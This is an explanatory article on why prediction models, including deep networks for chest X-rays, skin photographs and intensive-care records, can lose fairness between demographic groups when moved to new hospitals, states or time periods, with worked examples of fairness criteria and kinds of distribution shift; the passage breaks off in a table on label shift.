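# Fairness under distribution shift in deep neural networks: why models trained on data from different sources make unfair predictions

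## What do fairness and distribution shift mean for a prediction model?

A prediction model estimates something unknown about a person, such as whether they have a disease or will repay a loan, from data already available. Developers build it from past cases with known outcomes and then apply it to new people. Research on algorithmic fairness compares how well a model serves groups of people who share a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age band. Research on distribution shift studies what happens to a model when the new people, or the equipment and practices that produce their data, differ from those behind the past cases. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that involves both, in which a model that meets a fairness criterion in one hospital may fail it in another.

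### A network that reads chest X-rays

A classifier is a prediction model whose answer is a category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a patient-care network in Indiana. If doctors at NIH used the network trained at Mount Sinai, the patients and recording conditions at Mount Sinai would form the training distribution, and those at NIH the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Here the shift reduced the network's area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of a classifier's performance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen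 sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It fell from 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai to 0.717 on images from NIH.

The classifier is a deep neural network: a long chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers, with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For an image x it returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of pneumonia. Ordinary training, which the field calls empirical risk minimization, looks for the weights that make the average error on the training data as small as possible:

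minimize (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training images, yᵢ is 1 if patient i has pneumonia and 0 if not, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong score. Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy penalty, which is −log f(x) for a sick patient and −log(1 − f(x)) for a healthy one. For a sick patient, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The training program calculates which small change in each weight would lower the average penalty, makes the change, and repeats this with more images. The formula contains no term for groups. If older patients supply 5% of the images, those images have 5% of the weight in the average, so a network can reach a low average even if its predictions for older patients are poor.

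Before making its final prediction, the network computes a representation, an internal numerical description of the image. We can write this as R = h(X) and f(X) = g(R), where h is all the layers up to the representation and g is the last step. The pneumonia networks reduced an image of 224 × 224 pixels to 15 numbers. Training favors any information in R that helps predict the outcome in the training data, which can include shortcuts, features with no stable connection to the disease.

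To turn scores into decisions for doctors, the hospital picks a threshold t, and the network flags every patient with a score of t or more. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of sick patients that the network flags. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags. Lowering t never reduces either rate. Zech and colleagues chose a new t for each test set to flag 95% of the sick patients, as a screening program might. Choosing t this way requires local cases with known diagnoses, which a hospital that has just acquired a network may not have.

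### Fairness criteria, computed from one table

Zech and colleagues studied accuracy across hospitals, not fairness between groups, so this comparison uses invented patients. Suppose the network scores 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients and, to keep the arithmetic short, gives only three different scores. The threshold is 0.5.

| Score | Older, pneumonia | Older, no pneumonia | Younger, pneumonia | Younger, no pneumonia |
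|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 450 | 80 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 225 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 200 | 800 |

Prevalence, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is 40% among the older patients and 20% among the younger. A denotes a patient's group, Y the true outcome, S the score and Ŷ the decision, which is 1 when S ≥ t, the threshold.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups:

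P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The network flags 500 older patients (50%) and 200 younger ones (20%). The fairness gap, the difference in a given rate between two groups, is 30 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to requiring equal rates because a lender could comply by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. The requirement also rules out a perfect predictor wherever the outcome is more common in one group. A flawless pneumonia detector would fail it by flagging 40% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones.

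Their alternative is equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect predictor always passes, but the network in the table fails. Its true positive rate is 87.5% (350/400) for older patients and 60% (120/200) for younger ones, and its false positive rate is 25% (150/600) for older patients and 10% (80/800) for younger ones. A younger patient with pneumonia is more than three times as likely to go undetected as an older one. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates.

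Predictive parity requires equal shares of correct predictions among the positive predictions:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Of the flagged older patients 350 in 500 have pneumonia, or 70%. Of the flagged younger ones it is 120 in 200, or 60%.

Calibration by group concerns the score and not the decision. Among patients with the same score, the same share should be sick in each group:

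P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this definition. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) adds the requirement that the share equal s. The network also passes this stricter test. In both groups, one in ten patients with a score of 0.1 is sick, as are half of those with a score of 0.5 and nine in ten of those with a score of 0.9.

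A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out, and the table shows how. Half of the flagged older patients have a score of 0.9, compared with a quarter of the flagged younger ones. If the hospital raises the threshold to 0.9, predictive parity holds exactly, at 90% in both groups, but the true positive rates drop to 56% and 22.5%. Calling a model "fair" therefore means little without specifying the criterion and the threshold.

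*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) describes another family of criteria, which consider only the group that the model serves worst. At the 0.5 threshold, the network decides correctly for 80% of older patients and 84% of younger patients, so worst-group accuracy is 80%. By this measure, the network serves older patients worse, even though it misses far more of the sick among younger patients. Most younger patients are healthy, so the network can flag few of them and still be right most of the time.

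### Why calibration and equal error rates usually conflict

If a risk score is calibrated for each group, the scores of a group's healthy patients add up to the same total as the amounts by which its sick patients' scores fall short of 1. When one group has more sick and fewer healthy patients than another, the average error for sick patients and the average error for healthy patients cannot both be the same across the two groups, unless all the errors are zero.

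In the table both totals come to 130 for the older patients, which is 0.33 per sick patient and 0.22 per healthy one. For the younger they come to 114, or 0.57 and 0.14. Kleinberg and colleagues proved the general result: calibration within groups is compatible with equal average scores among the sick and equal average scores among the healthy only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is the same in both groups. The theorem holds however anyone computes the score, so a deep network cannot escape it. Chouldechova derived the counterpart for decisions. With p for prevalence, PPV for the share of correct predictions among the positive ones, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

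FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a model can have equal true positive rates (TPR) across groups and still satisfy predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive values (PPV). If two groups have the same TPR and PPV but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ.

This work was prompted by COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analyzed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score was approximately calibrated for both groups, but it wrongly labeled black defendants as high-risk considerably more often than white defendants.

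*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that calibration and equal error rates can both hold when the inputs are informative enough. The impossibility theorems apply both demands to a single output, whereas this paper requires calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions made from it at a common threshold. The paper constructs such a score for COMPAS. Predictive parity still fails in this solution, as the equation implies.

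### Kinds of shift

Write P for probabilities in the training distribution and Q for probabilities in the deployment distribution.

In demographic shift, the relative sizes of groups change, so Q(A) ≠ P(A). The mean age of patients in the pneumonia data was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, so age bands will have quite different sizes at the two sites. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a pure form of this shift, in which everything within each group stays the same.

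In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so that Q(X) ≠ P(X). The standard medical example is a new scanner. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) imagine a brain-tumor model that researchers develop on images from a 3-tesla magnetic resonance scanner and clinics then use with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Some authors, including Barrainkua and colleagues, use the term only when nothing else changes, so that Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also uses this narrow definition. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a later survey, requires only that the distribution of inputs differ. Schrouff and colleagues also use the term broadly and call the narrow case "exclusive covariate shift". The narrow definition makes a strong assumption, because a new scanner alters how the same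 anatomy looks, and a given pattern of pixels may then no longer correspond to the same probability of disease. For this reason, Castro and colleagues distinguish "acquisition shift" (different equipment) from "population shift" (different people). A correction that assumes Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X) can fail on a shift that fits only the broad definition.

Label shift occurs when prevalence changes, so that Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but the features of sick patients and of healthy patients keep the same distributions, so that Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). Zech and colleagues counted pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Prevalence can also change by different amounts in different groups. Asiaee and Aryan study this form of label shift, which preserves equalized odds but generally not demographic parity.

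Labeling practice can also change, so that two hospitals give the same image different labels and Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and mention differing grading scales, or senior radiologists at one site and trainees at another. The pneumonia data probably contain an example. A rule-based program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, a statistical model fitted to 405 hand-labeled reports produced those for Mount Sinai, and human curators labeled the Indiana images. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from labeling rather than disease, but we can't tell how much from the counts alone. Even a small labeling choice can matter. The labeling program for *CheXpert* (2019), a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, marks some findings as uncertain, and a team that counts "uncertain" as sick gets different outcomes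 from the same images than a team that counts it as healthy. Castro and colleagues see no clear way to correct annotation shift without assuming how the labels changed, other than harmonizing the labels or relabeling some of the data. Confusingly, Schrouff and colleagues use "label shift" for both changed prevalence and changed labeling.

Group sizes, outcomes and inputs can also change together, which is called compound shift. Barrainkua and colleagues think most real shifts are compound. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device, which produces different pictures and, if some communities get access to it before others, also changes who the patients are and how ill they are. They tested for each of these changes in photographs of skin conditions, comparing cases from 17 American sites with cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older (median age 44 against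 40). Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same diagnosis and the same kind of patient.

Telling the components apart matters because recalibrating a model's outputs can repair a change in prevalence but not the other components. It is also hard, because a new scanner and a change in prevalence can alter the distribution of a model's outputs in similar ways (*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, 2024).

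### One data source or several

Unfairness can accompany a shift in two situations. In the first, a model is trained in one setting and used in another, as when the Mount Sinai network was applied to NIH images. In the second, the training data come from several data sources, where a data source is a single hospital, region, department or dataset. For example, Zech and colleagues also trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and tested it in Indiana. In this situation, the sources differ from one another before the model is deployed. NIH supplied about 73% of the pooled images, but Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pool, so knowing an image's source helps considerably in predicting the diagnosis.

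Research on fairness under shift began around 2017. The earliest directly relevant paper that Barrainkua and colleagues cite is from that year, by Chao Lan and Jun Huan. It describes "discriminatory transfer", in which reusing knowledge from one prediction task made a model more accurate on another task but less fair. The oldest method in the table in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) is a 2018 one by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou. Nearly all of the early work dealt with models trained on a single source. In November 2022 Barrainkua and colleagues still listed training on several sources as future work, and only four of the 26 methods in the 2024 table use more than one source.

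## Does a model that is fair where it was trained stay fair elsewhere?

A model that is fair where it was trained is often unfair elsewhere. Some of the clearest evidence comes from models much simpler than deep networks, in a setting where differences in labeling are unlikely to explain the unfairness. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households each year. In the income task, a model uses ten features to predict whether a working person over 16 earns more than $50,000. Each state has a separate dataset for each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a model on one state and test it on another where the survey, the features and the definition of the outcome are the same and only the people differ.

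### Income models moved from state to state

Ding and colleagues trained a model on data from one state using gradient boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They then measured the model's accuracy and its racial gap in positive predictions in that state and in the 49 others. They also tested a version corrected with a method from Hardt and colleagues, which leaves the trees unchanged but sets a different threshold for each racial group so that equal shares of each group get a positive prediction.

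For both versions, accuracy and the racial gap varied substantially and unpredictably across other states, and either could get better or worse. Models that met demographic parity in their training state often failed it elsewhere. The thresholds were fitted to the training state's scores, so they may not select equal shares of each group in a state where the scores are distributed differently. These models were decision trees, so the failure is not limited to deep networks.

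Even when a model was tested in the state where it was trained, the same correction had different effects from state to state. Adjusting the thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. Another method, learning fair representations (LFR), re-encodes the data before training so that it reveals less about race. LFR cut the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others.

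Ding and colleagues then asked whether a developer should correct one model for the whole country or a separate model for each state. They tested each state model only in its own state and added up the results nationally. They measured the racial gap as the share of white people who received a positive prediction minus the share of Black people who did.

| Model | One national model: accuracy | One national model: gap | Separate state models: accuracy | Separate state models: gap |
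|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7% | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6% | 79.4% | 14.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3% | 80.2% | −0.6% |

State models were about one percentage point more accurate than the national model, and LFR reduced the gap more when applied state by state. With separate thresholds, both approaches come close to parity, but a national correction may leave gaps within individual states, and state corrections may leave a gap across the country. A developer who promises demographic parity therefore has to say for which population. For example, suppose one state gives positive predictions to 50% of each group and another to 30% of each. If 80% of white workers but only 40% of Black workers live in the first state, the national rates are 46% and 38%, a gap of 8 points, although neither state has a gap.

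Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Context matters for fairness*. They used the 2019 data and linear models, grouped people as white, Black or other, and measured gaps in false positive and false negative rates. They tested each state's model in all the other states and compared it with a national model trained without the state being tested. The national model's gaps were smaller and varied less. This remained true after they corrected both kinds of model by reweighting the training examples and penalizing predictions that depended on race.

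The two results are compatible because Ding and colleagues tested their state models in the same states they were trained on in that comparison, while Ghodsi and colleagues tested theirs in other states. Training on local data works well for that place, but training on a broader sample transfers better to places the model has not seen. Some of the national model's advantage may come from the amount of data, since the Wyoming sample had 3,154 people and the national sample had about 1.67 million. Even after correction, the national model still had large gaps between white and Black people in six states, including Montana and South Dakota. The Montana data contain only 20 Black people, so the gap there could easily be due to chance in who answered the survey.

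### Changes over time

Moving a model forward in time did much less harm in the census data. Ding and colleagues trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, and the racial gap stayed essentially constant. Models they had corrected to meet demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018.

They left open why moving to a later year does less harm than moving to another state. One likely reason is that most people in the American workforce in 2018 were already in it in 2014, whereas the states differ greatly from one another. In Ghodsi and colleagues' data, 30% of the people in Mississippi are Black, compared with 0.4% in Montana. The two tests are also not quite comparable, because the test over time used a national model and the test across states used state models.

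*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found less stability in medical models. The researchers trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on operations that the US Department of Veterans Affairs carried out in 2013. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The researchers then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on almost 1.6 million further operations.

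The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients, so the gap grew. Accuracy was initially 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men, and this gap grew for all three outcomes. High overall accuracy was easier to reach for women because they had fewer complications. However, the pneumonia model detected a smaller share of actual cases in women, with a true positive rate 18 points lower than for men in 2013.

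By contrast, the difference in calibration between Black and white patients was mostly stable, and the difference between women and men shrank for two of the outcomes. For pneumonia, it shrank because the scores became less reliable for men, so the change was not an improvement. Davis and colleagues also recalibrated the models whenever calibration worsened in the population as a whole. This returned the accuracy gap between women and men to about its original size in the readmission model, but did not help in the pneumonia model.

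These findings are compatible with the census result, because Davis and colleagues did not track demographic parity and the ten years they studied included the coronavirus pandemic. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that fairness will last just because it lasted from 2014 to 2018 in one survey.

### A skin-condition network in Colombia

The most closely studied failures in deep networks are the two in Schrouff and colleagues' 2022 paper. For the first, they trained a ResNet, a standard type of image network, on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service, in which doctors diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The network chose among 26 common conditions and an "other" category, and they counted it as correct if the true condition was among its top three guesses. They trained ten copies so that the results would not depend on a single run.

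On 1,924 American cases held back for testing, the network's accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference between age groups was 12.86 points. A careful reviewer who saw only the American results could reasonably have passed the network as fair, because its accuracy there was similar for every age and sex group.

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their graph has three variables: age and sex (A), the skin condition (Y) and the photographs (X). Age and sex affect which conditions people get (A → Y) and how their skin looks (A → X). The condition also affects how the skin looks (Y → X). A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, so Y has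 one parent (A) and X has two (A and Y).

They then added a variable for the environment, here written E, which is 0 for American cases and 1 for Colombian ones. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's distribution differs between the two countries even among cases whose parents have the same values. For the skin condition, the question is whether

P(Y | A, E = 0) = P(Y | A, E = 1)

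A simple count of diagnoses is not enough, because actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, could be more common in the Colombian data only because the patients there are older. The test therefore first removes the effect of age by giving each case a weight of one divided by its age group's share of the dataset. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people over 65 make up 10% of the American cases and 20% of the Colombian ones. An older American case then has a weight of 1/0.10 = 10 and a younger one 1/0.90 ≈ 1.1, while the Colombian weights are 5 and 1.25. Older and younger people now have equal total weight in both datasets. If actinic keratosis is still more common in the Colombian data, this difference in age cannot be the reason.

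The full procedure for one variable goes as follows:

1. Divide each country's data into two parts, one for computing weights and one for the comparison.
2. Draw a random sample from each country's comparison part.
3. If the variable has parents, train a classifier to guess from the parents alone which country a case comes from, and turn its probabilities into weights.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the variable in each sample, and express the difference as a t-statistic, which measures a difference relative to its random variation.
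5. Repeat with new random samples and check whether the t-statistics center on zero. If they clearly do not, add an arrow from E to the variable.

Age and sex have no parents in the graph, so the researchers compared them directly. For the diagnosis, they ran one test for each of the 27 categories, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. Photographs have far too many pixels to compare this way, so the researchers replaced each case's photographs with the outputs of a network that predicts the diagnosis, then compared those outputs using weights for age, sex and diagnosis. One visible difference was the number of photographs people took. Among women over 65 with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data, although these medians come from only 61 and 18 cases.

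Age, diagnoses and images all differed, so the shift was compound, with arrows from E to all three variables. Schrouff and colleagues list conditions that guarantee a fairness gap carries over, but each requires some of these arrows to be missing, so none held here. The tests cannot show how much of the 12.86 points comes from each change, and this would be hard to find out when all three change at once.

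The researchers tested the procedure in two ways. When they compared random halves of the same data, it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should. When they created a shift by changing the number of younger patients with one condition in the American data, it found the right variables. But it compares only averages, and with few cases it can miss a real change, so the absence of an arrow is weaker evidence than its presence. The results also depend on the graph, which the researchers drew from their own understanding of the problem.

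### An age correction in intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues' second case uses data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained a recurrent network, which processes a series of measurements in order, to predict from the first 24 hours of data whether a patient will stay for more than three days. They trained it on records from the medical, surgical and trauma intensive care units, which had 17,641 patients, and then applied it to the two cardiac units, which had 10,442.

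The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both the general and the cardiac units, but the groups with lower accuracy were different. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with low accuracy in the general units but among those with high accuracy in the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of the gap would have hidden this change. The gap between men and women rose from 1% to 2.7%.

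The researchers next corrected the network's predictions to meet equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The correction reduced the equalized odds gap there to 0.00001 and the accuracy gap from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, however, the same correction increased the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4%. A similar correction for demographic parity reduced the demographic parity gap to almost zero in the general units but slightly increased it in the cardiac units.

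The causal graph for this case has two more variables, patients' other illnesses and their treatments. The weighted tests found that the cardiac patients were older and more often male (65% against 50%). After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the cardiac patients still differed in five of 30 other illnesses. Their treatments still differed when the researchers adjusted for those illnesses as well. After adjusting for treatments too, the researchers found no further difference in laboratory results, vital signs or how many patients had long stays.

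In that last case, the correction failed even though the researchers found no direct change in the outcome, which suggests that the failure didn't come from labels that mean different things in different places. They point to the reason for admission, which influences nearly everything else about a patient but is not given to the network. A correction for age in the general units adjusts for the illnesses and treatments that go along with age there, and these are different among heart patients of the same age.

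### How much the gap varies among hospitals

Two case studies can show that fairness fails to transfer, but not how much variation to expect. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) used data from 2014 and 2015 on 70,126 intensive care stays in 179 American hospitals. They trained a model at each of the ten largest hospitals and tested it at the others. The models were logistic regressions, not deep networks. Each computed a patient's risk from a weighted sum of 14 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. Race was not an input.

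The researchers put African American, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and everyone else into another. They compared the groups' false negative rates, meaning the share of patients who died whom the model had classed as low-risk. In the median pair of hospitals, the two groups' rates differed by about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the pairs ranged from 4.6 to 16.8 points. The minority group had the higher rate in some pairs and the majority group in others.

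A hospital that checks only overall accuracy before adopting a model would learn little about its fairness. The median AUC at the new hospital was 0.80, close to what other researchers have accepted for such models, but hospitals where the AUC stayed high did not reliably have small fairness gaps.

Some of the spread is probably noise. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients. At typical death rates for these hospitals, perhaps three to seven of them died, so a single missed patient would change the false negative rate by 14 points or more. The researchers averaged over 100 random subsamples, but that doesn't make up for having so few patients. When they pooled hospitals into four regions, with 5,000 stays for training and 5,000 for testing, the median difference fell to 4 points. Singh and colleagues still conclude that pooling did not solve the problem, because the gap varied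 considerably between regions while the AUC hardly changed. Models trained in the Midwest and tested in the West had a gap of 6.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −7.7 to 17.4.

### A vision-language model for chest X-rays

Some newer networks learn from images together with text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which was trained on chest X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports, without diagnostic labels. To check for pneumonia, a user writes "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the network computes which sentence matches the image better. Training without diagnostic labels might make a model less exposed to the biases of the people who assign them.

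CheXzero's training images came from MIMIC, a collection from the same Boston hospital. Yang and colleagues tested it on MIMIC and on four outside collections (two American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese). They compared it with a conventional network trained on labeled images. On the MIMIC test images, the two were about equally good at recognizing X-rays with no abnormality, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84.

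On those Boston images, CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps than the conventional network for every attribute and task in the comparison. On the outside collections, the conventional network generally had the smaller gaps. Comparing only two networks does not establish that vision-language models transfer worse in general, but a separate experiment with 3,456 chest X-ray models also found that fairness where a model was trained did not reliably predict its fairness in new places.

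The Spanish collection allowed a broader test because doctors there had labeled many findings that are not in the usual American lists. Yang and colleagues selected 48 findings that had more than 100 examples and that CheXzero recognized reasonably well. The share of cases CheXzero missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 for 45 findings. The largest gap between the age groups, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes. That finding had 163 examples in total, so the gap may come from very few patients in one of the age groups.

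The gaps at the Spanish hospital are large, but they do not show that moving the model there caused them, because most of these findings have no matching Boston figures. CheXzero also had sizable gaps in Boston, where it wrongly classed sick women aged 18 to 40 as healthy about 20 percentage points more often than it did sick women over 80. The Spanish results do show that a network can recognize a condition well on average in a new country and still miss it far more often in one group than in another.

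On 666 images from a California collection, three radiologists had smaller gaps between groups than CheXzero did for each of the three conditions in the main comparison, although CheXzero was about as accurate as they were or better. Differences in how hard each group's X-rays are to read therefore don't fully explain the model's unequal results.

### Other recent tests

Fairness does not always get worse when a model is used on data from a new place. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) tested predictions about students at several universities. Combining the predictions of models from other universities by vote worked about as well as using a model trained on the university's own students, "at no cost to fairness". In health care, *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* (2025) applied a BERT-type network, a design first developed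 for text, to British medical records. In patients from a separate set of places, its AUC fell to 0.736 for men and 0.775 for women. The network had already been less accurate for men in the original data, and the gap between the sexes stayed at about 0.04 to 0.05.

A 2026 comparison of medical AI with clinicians, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, suggests that where patients live can matter for fairness the way a protected attribute does. In the country or city where they were built, the models were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. In other countries or cities, the models were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients outside the places where AI development is concentrated may therefore benefit less from the same product, even if it treats men and women there alike.

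Still, few studies both compare groups and test at a new site. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of networks that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a network at a center that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there dropped by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 compared results between groups of mothers, so at most 11 did both. Five of those 11 found gaps of more than five points by body mass, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy.

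Many recent fairness checks use patients from the same source as the training data. For example, *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared groups on fixed test sets for three clinical tasks. In one task, predicting deaths in intensive care, performance was significantly better for white than for Black patients. Such a check can reveal a problem before a model is deployed, but finding no gap is much less informative, because the model may still be unfair to patients from other sources, as the skin-condition network was.

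The evidence is thinnest for language models used as classifiers. A developer can describe someone in words, ask a general-purpose model such as Llama 3 whether that person earns more than $50,000, and treat the answer as a prediction. There seems to be no published test of whether a classifier of this kind that is fair in one hospital, state or country stays fair in another.

Researchers have instead concentrated on reducing the gaps within a given dataset. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reduced gaps between the sexes, and some gaps between white and Black patients, by more than 90% without retraining the model. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adjusts the predictions of closed commercial models after they are made, and tests this on the census income task that Ding and colleagues created. *Improving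 LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) uses two tasks from Ding and colleagues' collection, with the 2018 data for New York. Data for the other 49 states are public and in the same format, so repeating Ding and colleagues' experiment with a language model would be relatively easy.

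## Why does the gap between groups change when the population changes?

A fairness gap is a difference between two rates, so it changes when a move to a new setting alters one group's rate more than the other's. Write M for any such rate, for example the true positive rate. M_P(a) is group a's rate in the training distribution and M_Q(a) its rate in the deployment distribution. The group's change is Δ(a) = M_Q(a) − M_P(a). Then for two groups a and b

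M_Q(a) − M_Q(b) = [M_P(a) − M_P(b)] + [Δ(a) − Δ(b)]

The gap in deployment equals the gap in training plus the difference between the two groups' changes. This follows from substituting M_P(a) + Δ(a) for M_Q(a), doing the same for group b, and rearranging. Because the result is only algebra, it holds for any model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied it to a network trained on the CheXpert X-rays from Stanford and tested on the MIMIC-CXR X-rays from Boston. The network predicts "No Finding", so a false positive here is an ill patient whom the network classes as healthy. In the Stanford data, women and men had almost the same false positive rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points that could easily be chance. In Boston the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. The difference between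 those changes is 3.1 points, which brings the gap to 3.2. (The researchers give the Stanford gap as −0.1, so the figures add up only if that number is men minus women.)

This calculation shows which group lost more, but not why. An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), traces the rise to a shift in the network's operating point, the pair of true and false positive rates that its threshold produces. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximize the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. X-rays without findings made up 10% of the Stanford images and 39.8% of the Boston images. When positives are more common, the threshold with the best F1 score generally lets through more false positives. Part of the increase in both groups may come from the choice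 of threshold, and a hospital that kept the Stanford threshold could get different results.

A shift can affect some groups more than others, so the gap on data from the training source doesn't always predict the gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared the two gaps in many networks trained on the Boston images, for 16 combinations of a finding and a protected attribute. For effusion (fluid around the lungs) and age, networks with smaller gaps on the Boston images nearly always had smaller gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was −0.50 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the combination of sex and race, so networks that were fairer on the Boston images tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were weak. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for investigating why performance drops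 in particular subgroups. The method first tests whether changes in inputs or outcomes caused an unacceptably large drop in any subgroup, then searches for the specific variables that explain it.

### A change in prevalence alone

The easiest cause to work through is label shift within groups. Asiaee and Aryan assume that only prevalence changes, while the inputs of each group's sick members and of its healthy members keep their distributions:

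Q(X | Y = y, A = a) = P(X | Y = y, A = a), for y = 0 and y = 1

For example, pollution could make a lung disease more common in one group without altering how the disease looks on an X-ray.

A network computes its score from the input, so under this assumption the score distributions for each group's sick and healthy patients also stay the same. At a fixed threshold, the network therefore flags the same share of a group's sick patients (the true positive rate, or TPR) and of its healthy patients (the false positive rate, or FPR) as before. Each group's AUC also stays the same. If equalized odds held in the training distribution, it also holds in deployment.

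Demographic parity and predictive parity depend on rates that mix sick and healthy patients, so prevalence matters. With p for a group's prevalence,

share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

predictive value = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Suppose groups a and b both have a true positive rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a prevalence of 30%. Prevalence in group b then rises to 50%, and nothing else changes.

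| Per 1,000 people in group b | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 300 | 500 |
| Sick and flagged | 240 | 400 |
| Healthy and flagged | 140 | 100 |
| All flagged | 380 (38%) | 500 (50%) |
| Predictive value | 63% | 80% |

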